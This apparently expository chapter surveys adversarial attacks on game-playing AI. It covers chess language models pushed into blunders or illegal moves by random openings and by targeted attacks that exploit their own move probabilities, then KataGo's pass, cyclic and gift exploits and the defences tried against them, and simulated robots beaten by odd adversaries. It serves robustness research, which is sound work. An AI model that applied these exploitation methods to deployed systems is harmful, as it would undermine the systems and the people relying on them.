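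## Language models that play chess against random and strange moves

A language model trained on chess games learns to predict how a game record continues from text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This training does not reward winning. The model learns to predict the moves of both sides, whereas Leela's odds networks learn to predict human moves for one side. To play a game, a program gives the model the moves so far and plays the move the model predicts.

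A chess engine chooses its move from the current position and doesn't use the moves that led to it, apart from details such as repetitions and castling rights. A language model predicts the next move, and the earlier moves are evidence about who is playing. If a game is full of blunders, the players are probably beginners, so another blunder is likely. An opponent's nonsensical moves could therefore make the model play worse, even if the opponent sets no trap.

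Suppose half the games in the training data are between strong players, who blunder on 2% of their moves, and half are between weak players, who blunder on 20%. At the start of a game, the model should predict a blunder with probability 11%. If three of the first ten moves are blunders, the game is

(0.20/0.02)³ × (0.80/0.98)⁷ ≈ 240

times as likely to be between weak players, and the model should now predict a blunder almost 20% of the time. If it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, its own blunder rate nearly doubles. Always picking the single most likely move gives some protection, because weak players make many different mistakes and the best move may still be the most common one.

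### Games that start with 20 random moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small models of this kind on 16 million human games from Lichess, one character at a time, without giving them the rules. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying games from memory.

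The models played Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the models' scores over 5,000 games in each condition, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Model and starting position | Unchanged | "High skill" added | "High skill" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
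| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, the random moves took the 16-layer model from 144 points above its opponent to 279 points below it.

The last two columns come from changes Karvonen made inside the models. As a network processes text, each layer produces numbers called *activations*. Karvonen trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to distinguish games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The activations therefore contained an estimate of the players' strength, although the training text included no ratings. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill.

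He then averaged the model's activations over 2,000 high-skill games and over 2,000 low-skill games, and took the difference. When he added a small multiple of this difference to the activations during play, the 16-layer model's score after random openings rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering about half of what it had lost.

The same numbers were added to the activations at every move, so they could not indicate the best move in any particular position. The model must already have been able to play these positions better than it did. From the normal start, the change raised the score by only 2.7 points, so it did not simply improve play in general, although there may have been less room to improve there. Subtracting the difference from the activations in normal games cut the score to 11.9%. This suggests that, even in ordinary positions, a switch to weaker play could lower the score as much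 as random openings did.

Half the loss remains unexplained. Positions reached by random moves are unlike the model's training data, and the model may have misjudged them or lost track of the pieces. Unfair starting positions are a poor explanation, because random moves should help each side about equally often, which would pull the score towards 50%. The probe's result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe classified skill only as high or low and may have labelled anything unlike a strong player's game as low. The 43.2% figure was also the best result from several settings.

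In Karvonen's experiment, the 20 random moves came from both sides, and the opponent, Stockfish, then played its usual game. The experiment tested a strange start to the game, so it doesn't show how the model plays against a random opponent either.

### Maia-2 and deliberately weak play

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues studied weak play more directly in *Playing Dumb* (2026), using Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves. Maia-2 takes the position and the players' ratings as inputs, so it does not have to infer the players' strength from earlier moves. The ratings are grouped into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Researchers can therefore change the rating while keeping the position and the network the same.

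The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at some higher rating. At the low rating, the network might fail to represent some important fact about the position, or it might represent the fact without using it. To find out which, they trained probes for 172 facts, such as whether the opponent threatens a certain piece. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating.

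The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations produced at the highest rating. The earlier layers had not changed, so they had already been supplying the information needed for better moves. In another test, amplifying the internal features linked to a relevant fact raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

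For these results, Jiao and colleagues selected only positions that Maia-2 can solve at a high rating. They also trained a separate last layer for each of 71 facts, and a layer trained for one fact usually did worse than the original layer on positions that depended on a different fact. The facts describe the current board, so the study does not show whether long-term plans also persist at low ratings. They do not claim that general language models work the same way.

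The Maia-2 result makes Karvonen's explanation more plausible because it shows that a network can blunder even when its activations contain the information needed to avoid the blunder. However, the researchers set Maia-2's low rating themselves, so the result doesn't show whether random moves have the same effect on a language model.

### Legal moves that lead to illegal replies

A language model can also lose by making an illegal move, because it produces text instead of choosing from a list of legal moves as a conventional engine does. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether an opponent could cause this by playing only legal moves.

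The models had 86 million parameters and played Black. Each game began with ten moves from a game in the model's training data, then the opponent took over White. The opponent succeeded if the model gave an illegal move or wrongly ended the game. The table shows how often the opponent succeeded in 1,000 games against two models trained on human games.

| How White chose its moves | Model trained on 500,000 games | Model trained on 16 million games |
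|---|---|---|
| At random | 82% | 11% |
| The move the model itself thought most likely | 51% | 29% |
| A targeted attack | 100% | 48% |

The smaller model often failed even without random moves from an opponent. In ordinary games, 96.4% of its moves were legal, which gives it about a 52% chance of at least one illegal move in 20. When it played both sides, it failed in 76% of games, nearly as often as against random moves.

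The larger model's training games also came from a different source, so the number of games may not fully explain the fall from 82% to 11%. Another set of models allows a cleaner comparison because all of them trained on randomly generated games. Random moves succeeded in 95% of games against the model trained on 500,000 games, 85% with two million and 67% with ten million. More training games helped, but random moves still succeeded much more often against the model trained on ten million random games than against the one trained on 16 million human games.

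The larger model failed more often against the moves it rated most likely than against random ones, mainly because it wrongly predicted that the game had ended. In about 70% of its training games, the players had stopped before the rules ended the game, usually because one of them resigned. The text of such a game stops without a final position, so the model had learned that games can end at any point. In Balogh and Jelasity's breakdown, the failure rate against likely moves was 29%, with 21 percentage points from wrongly predicted endings and 3 from illegal moves. Against random moves, it was 11%, with 2 points from wrong endings and 5 from illegal moves. These parts don't quite add up to the totals, but they suggest that random moves caused slightly more illegal replies than likely moves did.

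Games against the random mover were also shorter, presumably because the model often checkmated it, so the model had fewer chances to go wrong. After the opening, these games lasted about 50 moves, counting both sides, compared with 85 against the likely moves.

#### Targeted attacks

The targeted attack is a fitted adversary because it uses the victim's own move probabilities. For each legal move, it adds that move to the game and gets the model's probabilities for the reply. It then plays the move whose most likely illegal reply has the highest probability. If that probability is 3% for one move and 12% for another, the adversary plays the second. It can repeat this until an illegal move becomes the model's first choice.

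This original version succeeded in about 39% of games against the larger model. The variant in the table, which adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, did somewhat better. Neither version is designed to win at chess, and their choices would serve no purpose against an opponent that never moves illegally.

Two other attacks did worse than random moves against the larger model. One always played the move that the model rated least likely, and succeeded in 6–7% of games. The other chose moves that caused errors in a probe's reading of the board, and succeeded in about 6%. Surprising moves were therefore not enough to make the model fail, and the attack that did succeed searched for the model's mistakes.

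The sensible opening also helped the larger model. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests after random openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, counting both sides' moves.

| Opening | Random moves succeed | Original targeted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 11% | 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

Karvonen found that random openings made a model play worse, and here they made a model break the rules more often. Imitation of weak players cannot easily explain the rule-breaking, because weak players' illegal moves do not appear in the training games. It is more likely that the model handles unfamiliar positions poorly, and the same weakness may have contributed to Karvonen's result.

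Balogh and Jelasity also tried training models to predict every legal move instead of the one a player chose. With 16 million training games, the model lasted about 132 moves against a random opponent instead of 50, but it eventually failed in 91% of games. Many of these models became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so a random opponent could cause a failure just by surviving long enough.

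The two studies disagree about how much a model relies on the board a probe finds in its activations. When Karvonen removed a piece from that internal board, the share of moves legal without the piece rose from about 41% to 92%. In Balogh and Jelasity's attack on the probe, about four in five of the larger model's illegal moves were illegal even on the board decoded by the probe. The results may differ because Karvonen changed middle layers, while Balogh and Jelasity's probe used the last layer, where the network may already have chosen its move.

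### General models against a random mover

Kolasani and colleagues tested general-purpose language models, the kind most people use, rather than models trained only on chess games. Each model played Black against an opponent that chose its moves at random, usually for 30 games. On each turn, the model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. Its input did not include the earlier moves. A model lost if it gave three invalid answers in a row or went ten exchanges without making a move. A game was a draw if it reached 100 moves by each side.

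Forty-four of the models tested scored above zero. The table separates the 15 *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, from the other 29.

| Average result | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Lost through invalid answers or too many exchanges | 24.4% | 71.9% |

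Another 35 models scored zero, and every one of their losses was of the last kind.

The random mover therefore beat many of these models, but mostly because they forfeited. It still checkmated the non-reasoning models about four times as often as they checkmated it. Excluding the games they forfeited, those models won about 2.5% of the time, while a random mover wins about 7.7% of its games against another random mover. The limit of 100 moves probably explains part of this difference, because many random games last longer.

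A November 2024 version of GPT-4o played legal moves but often failed to checkmate an opponent that hardly defended itself. It forfeited none of its 71 games, but 87% of them reached the move limit. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won all 48 of its games.

Many forfeits had more to do with the test's format than with chess. Across a wider set of models, 62% of errors were invalid requests and 38% were illegal moves. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt and allowed no action except making a move, o4-mini's score at low effort rose from 73% to 97%. They also combined DeepSeek-R1, which often forfeited, with models that followed instructions well. The combination completed every game and scored 63%, compared with 32% for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

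In one variation, the researchers showed two reasoning models the full record of each game, including the random mover's moves, and both models blundered less. o4-mini's blunders fell from 11.2% of its moves to 1.6%, and Grok 3 Mini's from 9.1% to 3.5%. Their scores rose slightly or moderately. These figures are rough because each condition had only 30 games, but they give no sign that seeing bad moves made the models play worse. Both models had also been trained further to solve problems, so they may depend much less on continuing a text in its existing style than models without that training.

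Models that beat a random mover were not necessarily strong players. Against a chess engine with adjustable strength, o3 at low effort earned an estimated rating of 758, a little above the Chess.com average of 611. The random mover's rating on the same scale was −122.

General models struggled with unusual positions even when they had no opponent. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate pairs of equivalent positions. In one test, the researchers played random moves, removed all the pawns and rotated the board 180 degrees. Rotating a board without pawns should leave the evaluation unchanged, but no model's two scores were within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal. The test had no matching set of ordinary positions, so it cannot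 show how much of the problem came from the random moves.

### Results in late 2026

According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues Kolasani and colleagues' tests, most models in 2024 could barely compete with an opponent that played random moves. In 2025, better reasoning models could follow the instructions and win, so the organisers added the engine as a harder opponent.

A separate ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes models released up to November 2026. It fixes the random mover's rating at 400 and estimates the other players' ratings from their games. The word in brackets is the model's reasoning setting.

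| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (medium) | October 2026 | 2025 | 1902 to 2148 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 |
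| Random mover | – | 400 | Fixed | 2,003 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 (no thinking) | April 2026 | 103 | −90 to 295 | 20 |

All four models from late 2026 in the table are rated far above the random mover, but the newest models have played few games, so their order is uncertain. By the Elo formula, the random mover would score about one point in 40,000 games against Gemini 4 Carbon and one in 4,700 against Claude Fable 5.2. Such estimates are unreliable when the rating gap is large, for the same reasons that apply to Stockfish.

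Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.5 rates no higher than the random mover with high reasoning effort, and clearly lower without reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model built to continue text rather than chat, rates higher than many models released in 2026. Reasoning usually helps a lot. GPT-5.1 is rated 1430 with high reasoning effort and 487 without reasoning, based on dozens of games in each setting.

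The random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games in this ranking, or 73%. The ranking does not show how it won them, but random moves lead to checkmate too rarely to account for so many. Most of the wins probably came when opponents forfeited by making illegal moves.

Even the models at the top of the table sometimes attempt illegal moves. Gemini 4 Carbon's first attempt at a move was legal 99.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2's was legal 98.2% of the time. At 98.2%, a model has about a 52% chance of making at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game. A random mover therefore has the best chance of beating such a model under a rule that counts the first illegal attempt as a loss.

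## A Go program that beats professionals and loses to a player amateurs can beat

No adversary is known to beat a top chess engine, but several beat KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code and networks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the first two in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo plays far better than any human when it searches, and even without search its network plays like a weak professional. One of the adversaries still beat KataGo in 97% of games, and a Go novice on the research team beat that adversary.

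### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19, which gives 361 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A group that can neither make two such points nor escape is *dead*. Good players usually leave dead stones on the board, since capturing them takes moves and gains nothing.

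A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. In these experiments, each player scored one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point surrounded only by their stones. White got 6.5 extra points for moving second.

### Training against a fixed copy of KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead had their adversary play against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained it only on its own moves in those games, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass, but it could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position.

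The adversary used this access in its search by drawing its opponent's moves from KataGo's network. In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, a program predicts those moves with its own network. Suppose only one move can save a KataGo group, and KataGo's network gives that move a probability of 2%. In 98% of the simulations, KataGo plays something else and loses the group, so the adversary's search rates the trap highly. This is a form of opponent-model search with an unusually good model, although the model leaves out KataGo's own search.

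A network with random weights would lose every game against the full KataGo. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against early, weak versions, which the KataGo project publishes, and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough. For the second adversary, they then increased the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary could also learn from games it lost, because KataGo's training method makes the network predict other things besides the winner, such as who will own each point. These measures addressed the problem that may have held back Timbers and colleagues' adversary in chess.

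### The pass attack

The first adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest, which KataGo controls. By human standards, the scattered stones are dead. KataGo's network, playing without search, passes as if it had already won. The adversary passes too, and the game ends.

A computer then counts the score under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard rule set for Go programs. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. KataGo's version removes dead stones first, but only from areas that the opponent has no possible way to take. Suppose the adversary has 30 stones and 60 empty points in its corner. Scattered over the rest of the board are 20 more of its stones and 50 of KataGo's, and the remaining 201 points are empty. Human players would remove the 20 dead stones and give KataGo 271 points to the adversary's 90. Under the computer rules,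 the 201 empty points touch both colours and count for neither player, so the adversary wins by 110 to 50, before White's bonus.

KataGo could have won by playing on and capturing the scattered stones. In a sample of 250 games, it passed and lost in 247. After its last move before the pass, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, although it was one pass away from losing by 86.

The pass adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days (days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of what Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's own training took.

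A small amount of search stopped the attack. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. A stronger version that simulated KataGo's search as well as its network won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32. This is probably because a search that tries two passes in a row reaches the end of the game, where it gets the real score instead of the network's estimate.

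#### The objection about scoring rules

Some critics thought that KataGo passed because it had learned or been set to follow human custom, under which it would have won.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the options that make KataGo pass more like a person. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and the rules it lost under were at least as common in its training as any others. But the critics are right that the adversary's position was hopeless by human standards, so the result is weak evidence that KataGo misjudges the fighting and territory that decide human games.

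The same doubt applies to the passing exploit that Timbers and colleagues found in their copy of AlphaZero. Their adversary won about 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 800 visits, the copy was at least as strong as the world's 300th-best player and at most slightly stronger than the best.

To stop the pass attack, Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was certainly its own. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games in their main test. But passing is sometimes the right move, and another adversary learned to set up positions where it was. In one, KataGo would have won by 8.5 points by passing, but the ban made it give up a group and lose by 25.5.

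### Random moves against KataGo

Wang and colleagues also tested four untrained opponents that followed fixed rules. The first played random moves, except that it passed if KataGo had just passed and a second pass would win the game. The second placed stones at random as close to the edge of the board as it could, the third filled the board in a spiral, and the fourth copied KataGo's moves in mirror image.

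Of the simple opponents, the edge player did best against the newest KataGo network without search, winning 45% of its games as White, while the random mover did worse. Their wins usually came from White's 6.5-point bonus, and they almost never won as Black. None did well once KataGo used four visits per move.

An older network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, lost every game to the random mover and the edge player when it played without search. With the passing patch, the same network lost only to the mirror player, which shows that the random mover had been winning because the network passed early.

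These wins happened only because the network ended the game too soon. The random mover needed just one correct move, a pass that the researchers had programmed in. With the patch, the newest network did well against all four opponents even without search, losing only very occasionally to the mirror player. But the second trained adversary beat that patched network in all 1,048 games.

### The cyclic attack

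Wang and colleagues trained this second adversary against KataGo with the passing patch. It wins by capturing a large group, so the result does not depend on how the players treat dead stones.

They describe one game in detail, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo put its own chance of winning above 90%. The rest of the game went as follows:

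1. At move 20, the adversary began a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead. Elsewhere it mostly played close to the edge and let KataGo take the centre.
2. KataGo surrounded the small group, and its surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
3. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo often played elsewhere.
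4. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It did not, and from then on the ring could not escape.
5. The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo had lost too much to recover.

Someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. The usual defence is to capture the small group inside the ring, which has few liberties, before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

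The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo plays better than any human at about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The weaker player's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so it could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be extraordinary against an opponent that strong.

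The adversary used 600 visits per move, and its network needs about one-fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's does for each position, so it did not win by calculating more. Giving it more than 600 visits did not help.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, more than 100 times as many as the pass attack. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a later estimate of KataGo's compute lowers the share to 10%. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half the training, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

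### How far search helps

To see whether more search would have helped KataGo, a Go expert on the team took ten games it had lost and picked the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo had played those games with 1,600 visits and had chosen a losing move in all ten positions. With 50,000 visits it chose a correct move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

This is the horizon effect again, but the adversary could adapt to longer searches. When the early version beat low-search opponents, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. When the fully trained adversary beat KataGo at ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Training against victims that searched more had apparently taught the adversary to set up captures that take more moves to complete.

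The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five. The researchers had picked games that KataGo had already lost despite a long search, so we cannot infer from them how often a billion visits would be enough.

### Amateurs beat the adversary

The novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, and beat the pass adversary overwhelmingly. The researchers then let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

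The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. However, even against humans, the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much, because the adversary also did worse against other versions of KataGo.

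Elo ratings fail to predict these results. KataGo with 4,096 visits has an estimated rating of about 5,120, on a scale where the best human had 3,845 at the time. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it 623 points higher, at about 5,750. At that rating, the Elo formula predicts that the best human would score one point in 57,000 games against the adversary.

The adversary also loses some games to KataGo through its own weak play. In each of ten losses the expert examined, the adversary had built a ring or something very close to one. In four of them, it could have captured the ring but let KataGo save it, in some cases because its search had assumed that KataGo would not defend.

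### Other programs and human players

The cyclic adversary also won a few games against programs it had not trained against. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142, with both programs searching enough to play better than any human. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it was often wrong about what these opponents would play. A win rate of 4–6% is low, but a beginner should never win such games.

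People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on KGS, which another person ran, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to any opponent.

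Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, the inner group was in place by move 36. By move 95, Pelrine had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for capturing the ring to decide the game.

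Other players have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. Because people can learn the attack and use it on several programs, it cannot be a memorised sequence of moves or a quirk of one network.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

KataGo misjudges the ring itself. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The difference broke the ring but barely affected the score, the safety of any group or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions in a pair very differently.

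David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the program may misjudge a ring of stones because it counts the same liberties more than once. KataGo uses a *convolutional network*, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a group's liberties travels along its stones. In a ring, that information can go all the way round, so a ring with three liberties might look as safe as a group with six or nine.

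Self-play would correct this error if it came up often enough. But KataGo's developer explains, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work by the same research group, that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. What it learns about ordinary fights between large groups doesn't carry over well enough to rings. Rings also vary in size, liberties and contents, so there are a huge number of cases to learn.

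Self-play is also limited because both players share the same errors. If both copies of KataGo rate a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack or defend it, and the game may end without revealing the mistake. Idealised forms of self-play provably approach a minimax strategy, but that proof does not cover a network trained on a limited number of games.

Researchers can find other misjudged positions by changing the board directly. Lan and colleagues (2022) added two stones to positions, which made KataGo play badly with fewer than 50 visits but hardly changed its evaluation at 800. Wang and colleagues object that no player can add stones in a real game, and that the altered record made it look as if KataGo had just played a poor move. They also built a strange position in which Black can always win by connecting its groups. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. Unlike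 these tests, the cyclic adversary had to reach its positions by legal play from an empty board.

### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect Go programs. The first was already part of KataGo's development. In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, many taken from the adversary's games. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

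This worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won only 5.9% of games against a new KataGo network without search, and none of 400 when the network searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks. It recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, but as it adapted to the newer networks, its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

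Tseng and colleagues trained a new cyclic adversary that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The KataGo project added positions from this attack to its training data in February 2024, and by May the same adversary won only 3% of games. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made larger, longer rings and beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

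That last adversary started from one that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training. KataGo had learned to handle the rings in its training data, but not rings in general. Human players find the new rings hardly any harder to handle than the old ones.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also started from an early version of the adversary that did not yet use rings, hoping to find a different attack. This produced the *gift attack*, which beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

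It relies on the *superko* rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attack works in four steps:

1. KataGo has one stone in a small space next to a dead group of the adversary's. It adds a second stone there for no good reason.
2. The adversary captures both stones with a single stone.
3. KataGo now needs to capture that stone. But doing so would leave just its original stone in the space, exactly as before step 1, so superko forbids the move.
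4. The adversary uses the delay to make its dead group safe, which costs KataGo the game.

KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He estimates that the choice of rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes also occur in normal games, where they are harmless because the moves come in a different order, so the network has probably learned to treat the shape as always harmless.

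The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The attack's win rate fell sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could reproduce the attack when KataGo played without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. After the KataGo project added positions from the gift attack to its training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

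### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was to find new attacks before anyone else did. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the cyclic adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each defence round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

Each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still defend against the earlier ones. But it seldom reached a 100% win rate, even though its opponent played terrible Go. The adversary from the ninth attack round then beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

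The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had not been in the earlier rounds. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, again with rings, but only 4–5% at 4,096 visits. The final KataGo was therefore harder to beat in some ways, at least for an attacker with a limited budget. The defence lowered its strength in normal play by about 100 Elo points.

The nine rounds of searching for attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the nine defence rounds. If a method that needed less computation could find many different attacks, KataGo could train against far more of them. Tseng and colleagues think this might eventually produce a secure program.

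### A transformer network

As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks caused the weakness by training a Go program with a *vision transformer* instead, which divides the board into small patches and can directly compare any two, however far apart. With 65,536 visits per move, the program won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat this way.

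In one position on a small 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. So a transformer can make the same mistake. Wu's idea about information going round the ring therefore cannot be the whole explanation unless something similar happens in transformers. Self-play training, which both programs used, is a more likely common cause.

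The transformer's one loss to a professional supports that explanation. The transformer misplayed the "Flying Dagger", a complicated opening sequence that early versions of KataGo also played badly. Wu had fixed this in KataGo by adding positions from the sequence to its training. The transformer trained without those positions and developed a similar weakness.

The transformer in this test had only 16 layers and much less training than KataGo, so a larger one might do better. Its attacker also received more total training than the transformer did, whereas KataGo's attackers needed only a fraction of KataGo's training.

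| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits | Won by the adversary | Adversary's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
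| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### KataGo since May 2024

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger and stronger networks that KataGo had just begun to release, so their results don't show how the networks of 2025 and 2026 would do. The old adversaries would probably do badly against these networks, as they did each time KataGo trained on their games. A newly trained adversary is a much harder test, and KataGo had failed it every time up to May 2024.

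## Simulated wrestlers and video-game bots beaten by odd behaviour

A few years before the attacks on KataGo, *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) described adversaries trained to beat specific simulated robots. Some won physical contests without ever standing up. Video-game bots trained by self-play have had similar weaknesses, and human players found several of them without training a program to do it.

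### Robots that lose to an opponent on the floor

The contests take place in MuJoCo, a program that simulates physics. Each robot controls its own joints and observes the positions of its opponent's joints. In "You Shall Not Pass", a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. "Kick and Defend" is a penalty kick. In "Sumo", a robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent has fallen.

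Another team had already trained the victims by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's network fixed and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network, whereas KataGo's adversaries could use KataGo's network in their search. Training rewarded Gleave's adversary for winning and penalised it for losing or drawing, but did not reward it for moving like a runner or a wrestler.

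In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary drops to the ground and lies in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary wins 86% of games this way, while a normal blocker wins 47%. In Kick and Defend, the adversary is a goalkeeper that never gets up. In Sumo, the adversary would lose by falling, so it kneels in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Two other victims coped better and lost more often to normal opponents than to the adversary.

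Gleave and colleagues also tested two very simple opponents, one that acted at random and one that applied no force to its joints.

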